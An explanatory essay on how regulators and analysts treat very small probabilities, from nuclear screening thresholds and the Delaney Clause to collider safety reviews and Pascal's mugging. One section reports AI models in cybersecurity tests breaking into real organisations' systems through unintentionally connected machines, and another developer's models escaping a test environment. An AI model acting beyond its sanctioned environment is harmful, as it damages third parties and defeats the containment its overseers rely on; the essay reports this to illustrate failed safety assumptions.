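Newer reactors have a much lower core damage frequency from internal events (accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant), at around 10⁻⁶ a year. For Westinghouse's AP1000 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, tells analysts to adjust the criterion to the plant's baseline risk. One per cent of 10⁻⁶ gives a criterion of 10⁻⁸ a year, so a hazard has to be a hundred times rarer than at an older plant before the operator can leave it out.

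Meteorites show the effect. Fiely and colleagues sort them by size, because small ones are common and do little damage while large ones are rare and devastating. Objects between 25 and 50 metres across hit the Earth about 0.00873 times a year, or once in 115 years. According to the simulator that the authors used, such an object produces winds of 100 miles per hour up to 24 km away, which they cautiously assume would damage a plant. A circle of that radius covers about 1,800 of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, so the frequency for any particular plant is

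0.00873 × 1,800 / 510,000,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year

Adding the other meteorite sizes brings the total to 6.15 × 10⁻⁸. Even if every damaging impact destroys the core, that is well below the threshold for an older plant. It is about six times the lower threshold that applies to a newer plant at the same site.

The comparison is somewhat pessimistic, because 6.15 × 10⁻⁸ is the frequency of damaging impacts, while the threshold is for core damage. If fewer than about one in six such impacts damaged the core, meteorites would contribute less than 10⁻⁸. But showing this would require the kind of work that screening is meant to avoid.

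Solar flares raise a different difficulty. A strong flare can induce currents in transmission lines and cut a plant off from the electricity grid. Fiely and colleagues expect a storm stronger than that of March 1989 about 0.02 times a year, and they put the chance that the loss of power then damages a modern reactor's core at one in a million or less. The product is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is already over the line. For flares larger than any on record, they have no events to count. They use a standard statistical formula that adds half an event to the number observed, and since astronomers have seen no such flare in 400 years, they get

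(0 + 0.5) / 400 = 0.00125 a year

This adds only about 10⁻⁹ to the core damage frequency. But the estimate depends heavily on the half event, and another 400 quiet years would only halve it. To improve the estimate, analysts would need a physical theory of how large flares can become.

### Should the threshold follow the baseline?

The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on how people use the total risk estimate. If analysts kept the old threshold for a new plant, they could leave out a hazard contributing just under 10⁻⁶ a year. For an AP1000, that one hazard could be more than twice the whole internal-events estimate, which would make comparisons between designs misleading. A relative threshold limits such errors, although twenty omitted hazards at 1% each could still add up to a fifth of the total. But a relative threshold can also require more work on meteorites for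 a plant with better pipes, even though better pipes don't make a reactor more vulnerable to meteorites. That is odd if the purpose is to protect people living nearby.

Fiely and colleagues offer several remedies, one of which would let analysts compare a hazard with the plant's total risk from all hazards instead of the risk from internal events alone. For the AP1000 the total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, mostly from earthquakes and fire, so the threshold would rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. That change alone would not screen out meteorites or solar flares, because their preliminary figure for meteorites is three times the new threshold and the one for solar flares is slightly above it.

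They also argue that analysts learn nothing useful by refining the estimated frequency of an event that would destroy any plant, however well designed. And they would leave out disasters so large that a reactor accident would hardly matter, such as the impact of a meteorite more than 1.5 km across, which could kill a large fraction of humanity.

That last argument is about how much harm the reactor *adds*, so it would hold even if such impacts were common. It is convincing for a global catastrophe, but much weaker for the meteorites between 25 and 50 metres across that make up half of the total. Most people outside the 24 km circle would survive one of those impacts and could then be in the path of a radioactive release. The paper acknowledges that removing the largest meteorites would leave the total above the threshold. All of these remedies would reduce the work that Westinghouse and its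 customers have to do. The paper offers them for discussion with the NRC and the rest of the industry, and none is current policy.

An operator that screens out a hazard must still document why the hazard meets the criterion. Separately, American regulations require designers to protect a reactor's safety systems against the most severe natural events on record for the area, with a margin to account for the shortness of the record. The plant must also be able to cope with a loss of outside power from any cause, which gives it some protection against solar flares even if the model doesn't include them.

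### One in a million and the Delaney Clause

For chemicals that cause cancer, American regulators often use a lifetime risk of one in a million as the cutoff. The figure became established through the regulation of livestock drugs. In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give carcinogenic drugs to livestock as long as approved tests found no residue in the food. But chemists kept finding smaller traces, so the Food and Drug Administration had to decide how small a residue could count as none. Whipple notes in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* that by the 1980s chemists could detect some substances at parts per trillion that they would have missed entirely ten years before. In 1973 the agency proposed the amount that would give a consumer a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million, a figure that Mantel and Bryan, two statisticians at the National Cancer Institute, had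 suggested in 1961. It later settled on one in a million.

Nobody can observe a risk that small. Toxicologists give animals large doses and extrapolate downwards, usually by assuming that at low doses the risk is proportional to the dose. If a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight gives an estimated lifetime risk of 5%, then a risk of one in a million corresponds to

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 milligrams per kilogram a day

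The calculation usually includes cautious assumptions, so the true risk may well be lower. If all 340 million Americans had an added lifetime cancer risk of exactly one in a million, about 340 of them would get cancer as a result, or about five a year. No study could pick out those cases, because about 40% of Americans get cancer at some point anyway. The convention also varies. The Environmental Protection Agency generally accepts lifetime risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million when it cleans up contaminated land.

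Even when a livestock drug meets the FDA's standard, the manufacturer has to supply a test that can detect residues above the permitted level, and farmers may have to stop giving the drug for a set time before slaughter. As with the backup pump, the low risk depends on people continuing to take precautions.

For some other substances, Congress ruled out a threshold. The Delaney Clause, added to the law on food additives in 1958 and the law on colour additives in 1960, bars the FDA from approving any additive that it has found to cause cancer in humans or animals. In 1986 the FDA nevertheless approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated the lifetime risk to humans at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one, and argued that the law contained an unwritten exception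 for such trivial risks.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court ruled against the FDA. The judges did not dispute that the risks were tiny. They noted that a person who spends about 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington runs a lifetime risk of one in a million from the stronger cosmic radiation. The red dye carried a ninth of that risk, and the orange dye 1/19,000 of it. American courts often let an agency overlook trivial matters when following a law to the letter would achieve nothing. But the judges concluded from the wording of the Delaney Clause and the debates in Congress that Congress had deliberately adopted a rigid rule.

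The judges also saw that such a rule could make people less safe. The clause applies only to cancer, so a cosmetics company that has to give up a dye with a one in 20 million risk of cancer could replace it with one that has a one in 10 million risk of fatal poisoning. A threshold applied to all causes of death would favour the first dye. The judges thought it was for Congress to weigh this drawback.

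In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to withdraw approval for Red No. 3 in food and in drugs that people swallow. The dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the process responsible does not occur in humans. The clause still allows some small risks. In 1984 another appeals court allowed the FDA to approve a green dye containing traces of a carcinogen. The clause did not apply because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests, so the FDA could consider whether the risk from the impurity was small enough to accept.

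### Reasons for drawing the line

The aviation and nuclear thresholds are both set as a share of some total. This is a sensible way to limit the error in an estimate, but it does not show that the total is acceptable. Concorde's certifiers started from the accident rate of their time. If flying had been ten times as dangerous, the same steps would have allowed each failure condition a probability of 10⁻⁸. The method also depends on how finely engineers divide the total, since two failure conditions listed separately receive twice the allowance of the same two listed as one.

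The physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested that regulators could disregard radiation doses that are small compared with the natural background, for example those no larger than its normal variation from place to place. People move to Denver without worrying about cosmic rays, so it seems inconsistent to worry about an equal dose from a power station. The judges appealed to the same intuition when they compared the dyes with a stay in Denver.

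In *Naturalness and De Minimis Risk*, Sandin (2005) argues that this approach fails even if one can draw a clear line between natural and artificial risks. A risk's natural level may not be small enough to disregard. Radon, for example, is a natural radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and the Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. People test their houses for it and install fans to remove it. They may tolerate other natural risks because they cannot avoid them at a reasonable cost, but that does not justify letting a company add an avoidable risk of the same size. Small additions can also accumulate. If regulators disregarded every source that added less than a tenth of the natural dose, twenty such sources could nearly triple the dose.

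Comparisons with nature can still help people to picture a very small number. They cannot supply the threshold.

Whipple's case for setting aside low-priority risks, in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, is strongest for an agency that must by law regulate a whole class of substances but has too few staff to examine them all. Many of those risks would go unregulated under any system, so setting them aside often changes nothing for the people exposed. Companies also like this approach because it gives them a definite target.

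Saving effort is a better reason for ignoring a small risk than the appeal to nature, but it justifies less than people sometimes claim. It supports leaving a risk unexamined when examining it would take more effort than the result is likely to be worth. This gives no single cutoff, because it depends on how much effort the analysis takes and how bad the harm could be. The reason also stops applying once somebody has done the analysis. The FDA had already estimated the risks of both dyes, so it could not claim to be saving effort on assessing them. It wanted to permit them because it judged the risks acceptable. Adler doubts that even saving effort justifies a fixed cutoff.

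The FAA also has to ration effort, and it does so mainly by the severity of the failure. A brief design appraisal is usually enough for a failure of the in-flight entertainment, however often the screens break. A failure that could destroy the aircraft normally needs a detailed analysis, which the manufacturer cannot skip by asserting at the outset that the failure is too improbable to study.

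## What if the calculation behind a tiny probability is wrong?

When a detailed analysis produces a very small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake can matter more than the result. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) asks what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*, and the reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

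Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A). The term P(not A) is the model uncertainty, the chance that the theory, assumptions or calculation behind the estimate are wrong. Suppose the argument looks very solid, and the reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose she also thinks that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if it were flawed, again at one in a thousand. Her estimate should be

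P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. With the same two guesses, other calculated figures give these results:

| Calculated probability | Estimate after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
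| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Once the calculated figure is well below one in a million, making it smaller hardly changes the estimate. Even an apparent proof that the catastrophe is impossible leaves the estimate at about one in a million. Lowering it further requires either a more reliable argument or an independent reason to think the catastrophe improbable. This is why it makes sense that the FAA won't let a manufacturer rely on a calculated probability of 10⁻¹² for a single valve. The same doubt applies to nuclear analysts' frequencies for solar flares larger than any on record.

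A mistake could also have made the calculated probability too high, but correcting a figure of one in a billion can lower it by at most one in a billion and can raise it by almost one. For ordinary risks, the correction is too small to matter. Ord and colleagues point out that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a house fire would not justify more analysis, but the same additional chance of a billion deaths would.

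### How often are careful arguments wrong?

Nobody has measured how often assessments of catastrophic risk contain serious errors, so Ord and colleagues collect evidence from elsewhere. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. The researchers who counted them estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions follow fraud, but most follow honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

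Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, although they know that a mistake could kill someone. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Programmers used a standard search routine in the Java language for nine years before someone found that it failed on very long lists.

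Ord and colleagues conclude that one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. Physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth presumably take more care than a tired nurse calculating a dose, and a rounding error rarely reverses a conclusion. But their arguments are also much longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. Even if only one such argument in 100,000 were flawed, the estimate in the example would still be about 10⁻⁸, eleven times the calculated figure.

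An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newton's theory of gravity, build a model from the asteroid's measured position and speed, and then calculate its path. The theory could be inadequate, the model could leave out a planet that matters, or the astronomer could make a slip in the arithmetic. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and slips are independent of the other two, then

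P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If the theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing and each of the other two parts of the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance, the argument as a whole has about a 0.2% chance of failing.

Rechecking the arithmetic won't catch the other two kinds of error. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its temperature and the rate at which heat flows through rock. He got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. His calculation left out the heat that radioactive decay produces inside the Earth, and no colleague could have pointed this out because radioactivity had not yet been discovered.

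### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy from that fusion might fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated the probability as very low. But when the physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

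The next year Teller and two colleagues, Konopinski and Marvin, set out the argument in a classified report. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. If this loss exceeds the energy from fusion at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They had no measured fusion rate, so they based theirs on the size of the nuclei, in effect assuming that nuclei with enough energy to touch would fuse. They also assumed that each fusion released the largest plausible amount of energy. The losses were still greater than the gains, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case, at more than 100 billion degrees.

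A factor of 1.6 is not much, since a single slip by a factor of two could have wiped it out. But bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin was far larger. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. (For reasons of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data.)

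Assuming the worst about an unknown quantity protects an argument if the estimate of that quantity is wrong, but not if the model leaves something out. The three physicists knew this. They mentioned a remote possibility that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had considered, and recommended further work.

The best-known figure for this risk, three in a million, may not come from any calculation. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the writer Pearl Buck, who in 1959 interviewed Arthur Compton, the head of the wartime laboratory in Chicago. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths.

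Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had already written in 1976 that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities". According to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe also wrote then that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Yet Compton lived for three years after the interview appeared and apparently never corrected it. The figure was also later miscopied, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of what Buck reported.

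Bethe was right about the air. Nitrogen either can or can't sustain such a reaction, so three in a million can't be the share of bombs that would ignite the atmosphere. But the people at the test site in 1945 were relying on an argument about nitrogen, and a probability can describe how unsure they were of that argument even if the event itself was impossible. Three in a million isn't an absurd figure for the chance that a new argument with an unmeasured quantity in it is wrong, although nobody seems to have reached the figure that way.

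American bomb designers made a serious modelling error in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. They predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. Their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord and colleagues stress that the designers were experts in an exact science who knew that the stakes were high. The nitrogen argument came from the same laboratory and could have contained a similar omission.

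### The collider reviews

In 1999 newspaper reports raised the fear that a new particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York State, might destroy the Earth. Physicists most closely examined the possible danger from strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing an extra kind of quark. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet.

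Physicists had theoretical reasons to think that no such strangelets could form. The Moon's survival was also evidence against them. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often at higher energies than a collider can reach.

A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon leaves fast-moving debris, which might pass straight through, while a head-on collision in an accelerator can leave debris almost at rest. Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them and then explode. Dar and colleagues concluded from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that the risk from the collider was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

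Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated limit.

Two groups misstated to the public what their limits on the risk meant. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow. Multiplying 2 × 10⁻⁹ by 500 million gives 1, so the limit was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. Busza and colleagues, who wrote the official review for Brookhaven, had described limits as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised the remark, they withdrew it and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. Both groups had found upper limits, so the true risk could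 have been far lower, or zero.

Tegmark and Bostrom found a deeper flaw in the argument in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Even if collisions of this kind often destroyed planets, anyone asking about the risk would be living on a planet that had survived. They would see an intact Earth and Moon whether or not the collisions were safe, so the survival of one's own planet is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year. This supported the original conclusion, but the collider had been operating on the basis of a flawed argument.

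People feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create black holes, and some theories with extra dimensions of space allowed it to produce microscopic ones. The 2003 safety review dismissed the danger, arguing that these would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists expect but have never observed. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, notes that the 2008 review moved almost entirely to an argument from cosmic rays, and asks why. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which evaluated the 2008 review, described the change as adding further layers of safety, and the structure of the new argument supports that description. A critic could still suspect that the physicists had settled on the answer first, since the 2008 conclusion was at least as confident as the earlier one.

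Giddings and Mangano, two physicists on whose work the 2008 review relied, gave three arguments in sequence:

- Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes evaporate quickly.
- If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago.
- If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that astronomers can see are very old.

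Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody could be sure enough of an argument about new physics to justify that number as an overall estimate.

Ord and colleagues were not satisfied with the 2008 review. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for the collider's possible discoveries. With 6.5 billion people then alive, that would allow a probability of disaster of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument. The collider has since run without harm, but it almost certainly would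 have even if the risk had been one in a million.

### What can bring the estimate down

Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a flawed argument doesn't rule out every action. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but nobody knows of a way it could, and holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ at face value, a 10% chance that the right figure is 10⁻⁶ would raise the overall estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

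Adding a second argument that could still hold if the first is wrong lowers the estimate much more than adding another decimal place to the first. As with the three filters, three arguments that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed would all fail one time in a billion only if their flaws were independent. The first two arguments about black holes both depend on current theories of how black holes behave, so an error in those theories could well invalidate both. Suppose the first argument fails one time in a thousand, the second fails in a tenth of those cases, and the third fails in a hundredth of the cases where the first two both fail. All three then fail one time in a million. That is much higher than one in a billion, but a thousand times lower than the chance that the first argument fails.

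The third argument adds so much because it uses a natural experiment, which doesn't depend on whether Hawking radiation exists. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which CERN commissioned, compares the collider with cosmic rays that have struck the Earth, the Sun and denser stars at higher energies. If such collisions were dangerous, we should see the effects on these bodies, whatever the mechanism. The argument still needs some theory to show that the natural collisions would leave the same products and that the stars would stop them, but this is mostly well-tested physics. Using distant stars also avoids much of the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found, since astronomers could survive the destruction of a distant star and observe it.

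The chance of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), may also be tiny. Flawed arguments often have true conclusions, as the one for the Brookhaven collider apparently did. A physicist who finds a mistake in the calculation about white dwarfs should go back to what she would have believed without that calculation. A disaster would still require the collider to make black holes that are stable, lose their charge and grow quickly. The mistake makes none of these conditions more likely than it was before anyone did the calculation.

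This seems a better reply than Ord and colleagues allow when they treat 0.15% as too bold, but the physicist's opinion about untested physics is itself a rough judgement. Kent argued that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the physicist would have to put the yearly chance of disaster given a flaw below one in a trillion to meet that standard. She might reasonably call such a disaster very unlikely, but it is hard to see what could justify a figure that low.

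Ord and colleagues recommend that, in future assessments, separate groups repeat the calculations, and one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses the risk impartially. If a method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with records of past accidents.

### A test environment that was not isolated

The chance of disaster if the calculation is flawed is much harder to dismiss when a dangerous activity is safe only if a single assumption holds. Before releasing its Claude language models, Anthropic tests how well they can attack computer systems. In each test the model has to break into a fictional target, usually on a network with no connection to the internet. The company runs these tests without some of the safeguards it adds for the public, and writes that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so containment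 is A in the notation above.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how that assumption failed. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied test environments, some machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

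An engineer who assumed the network was sealed would have calculated that the probability of such an intrusion was zero, and her calculation would have been correct given that assumption. But the network was not sealed, and the models had instructions to break into something. Guardrails that use a model of the world to predict whether an AI system's next action is dangerous can fail in the same way.

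Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found intrusions in six, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same exercise and affected the same organisation, so this average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular test. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either. So for about three months, the lack of any alarm was almost no evidence that Anthropic's networks were isolated.

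It could have tested directly whether the machine could reach the internet, which is far easier than testing a theory of black holes. Anthropic says that measures such as checking every connection before a test and watching the logs while it runs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

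## Why not count every possible harm, however improbable?

Even a proof of safety could be wrong, so an analyst might leave every conceivable harm in the calculation, multiplied by its probability. This works well for most decisions. Suppose a faulty valve would crash an airliner carrying 300 people once in a trillion flight hours. Over 100 million flight hours, the valve adds 0.03 expected deaths, too few to affect any decision about the aircraft. The only harm in counting them is that it wastes some of the analyst's time.

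The trouble comes from harms so large that even a minute fraction of them is a lot. Suppose an agent can avoid a harm of size H, which has probability p, by accepting a certain loss c. Expected utility theory tells her to accept the loss whenever

p × H > c

So for any probability p above zero, avoiding a harm justifies a certain loss c if the harm is larger than c/p. When the certain loss is one death, a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm outweighs it if the harm would kill more than a trillion people. Only about eight billion people are alive, but a harm could be that large if future people count too. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the probability of extinction by one in 10³⁰ would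 be worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation.

Expected utility theory has no cutoff because one of its axioms, independence, rules it out. As Kosonen (2022) states it in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an agent who prefers X to Y must also prefer any nonzero chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided the alternative, Z, is the same in both cases. Someone who would rather her friend lived than died must therefore care, at least slightly, about a one-in-a-trillion chance of his death. Treating probabilities below some threshold as zero violates the axiom for every probability below that threshold.

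Another defence of the theory is that over many gambles, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Kosonen gives a case where this doesn't help. Every fifty years, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads would create a vast number of happy planets, and tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. The chance of at least one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), but Satan makes the prize big enough to compensate. Pascal maximises expected utility, so he accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

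### The St. Petersburg game

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the first version of a game that raises the same difficulty. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of tosses. Her expected winnings are

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

and the sum is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play. But if she paid $1,000, she would make a profit only if the first nine tosses were all tails, which happens once in 512 games. Buffon had a child play 2,048 rounds with prizes half as large, and the average prize was just under five crowns. Kosonen quotes Bernoulli as writing that no person of good sense would pay even 20 coins.

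No real casino could pay the largest prizes. If a casino had 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and paid that much for any game that lasted 40 tosses or more, the expected winnings would be only $41. But this does not solve the puzzle about rationality, because one can imagine a casino without that limit.

Bernoulli himself suggested ignoring the long runs of tails. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, quote his letter of 1714, in which he wrote that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". This is probability discounting, and the philosopher Bradley Monton named it Nicolausian discounting after him. Each outcome that survives the cutoff adds $1 to the value of the game, so a threshold implies a price:

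| Author | Threshold | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1777 | 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Condorcet, 1785 | 1 in 144,768 | $17 |
| Monton, 2019 | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |

Buffon chose his figure because it was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such a man does not worry about. Condorcet's oddly exact number has a similar origin. He took a man's yearly chance of dying suddenly to be 1 in 480 at the age of 47 and 1 in 580 at 37, and divided by 52 to get weekly figures. The difference is

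1/(52 × 480) − 1/(52 × 580) = 1/144,768

and he assumed that nobody would lose sleep over it.

Borel later used traffic deaths in Paris in the same way. All three men inferred which risks people may ignore from the risks they do ignore, and their answers depend on the period they chose. At Buffon's daily rate, a man of 56 has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, and he may well buy life insurance because of it.

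Monton holds that the threshold is subjective, within reason. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains that he worked backwards from the $50 he would pay to play the game, assuming that each extra dollar is worth as much to him as the last, and got a threshold between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹. A number obtained this way describes Monton's attitude to the game, so it can't justify that attitude. He justifies it instead on the grounds that a person lives only once and so can't average the results over many lives. Maximising expected utility can give her a high probability of a bad life in exchange for a tiny probability of a wonderful one.

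### Pascal's mugging

The St. Petersburg game needs infinitely many possible prizes, but a single finite prize can cause the same trouble. In Pascal's mugging, a case Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger promises a fantastic reward in return for a small payment. In Kosonen's version, he offers to use magic to give his victim a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If she thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, and she should hand over her money.

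In the negative form, the stranger makes a threat instead of a promise. He says he will torture a quadrillion people unless she gives him $10. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can and will do it, the expected number of victims if she refuses is 1,000. If that doesn't persuade her to pay, he can name a larger number. By the same reasoning, a minute chance of catastrophe could outweigh everything else she cares about.

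One reply is that her trust in the stranger should fall as his claims grow. If doubling the number of victims he names more than halves the probability that he means it, naming a larger number reduces the expected harm. The reply is reasonable when a liar can make up any number, but it doesn't cover every case it needs to. The size of a future civilisation, for example, depends on physics and history, and nobody has shown that the probability of a given size must fall faster than the size grows.

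Philosophers call the general attitude fanaticism. A fanatic prefers any tiny chance of a large enough gain to a modest but certain gain, and accepts a modest but certain loss to avoid any tiny chance of a large enough loss. More exactly, for any harm x that is certain to happen and any probability p above zero, there is some finite harm y such that a chance p of y is worse than x. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes fanaticism as an apparent counterexample to any theory that implies it.

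### The devil's trades

Rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a woman on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. When she accepts, he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of a per cent.

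| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them she has given up a certain year for almost certain death. The argument has two premises:

- A large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some slight percentage cut in its probability.
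- If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity).

The argument doesn't depend on the figures of ten and 0.1%. Suppose each trade cuts the probability by a millionth and some finite increase in the payoff makes up for it. Enough trades will still bring the probability below any chosen level. By transitivity, the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism, or "recklessness" as Beckstead and Thomas call it. Avoiding that conclusion requires either denying the first premise, which they call timidity, or giving up transitivity.

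The same chain of comparisons works for harms. Compare one certain death with a 99.9% chance of ten deaths, then with a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each prospect seems worse than the last. If so, a 2 × 10⁻²² chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ deaths is worse than one certain death, and someone ought to let a person die to avoid it. A timid person avoids this conclusion by denying, at some step, that the next prospect is worse. From that point, she would accept any number of extra deaths in return for a tiny cut in the probability.

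Beckstead and Thomas illustrate how strange this is with a raffle. A machine will save 1,000 people if the golden ticket comes up, which has a 10% chance. An engineer offers to change the machine so that it saves 10,000 people instead, but with a 1% chance of a malfunction, in which case it saves 999. A further change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change multiplies the likely number of survivors by ten and reduces the number saved in a malfunction by one. After a thousand changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 9.9% and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may rank this below the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, and would then imply that at least one of the engineer's changes made things no better.

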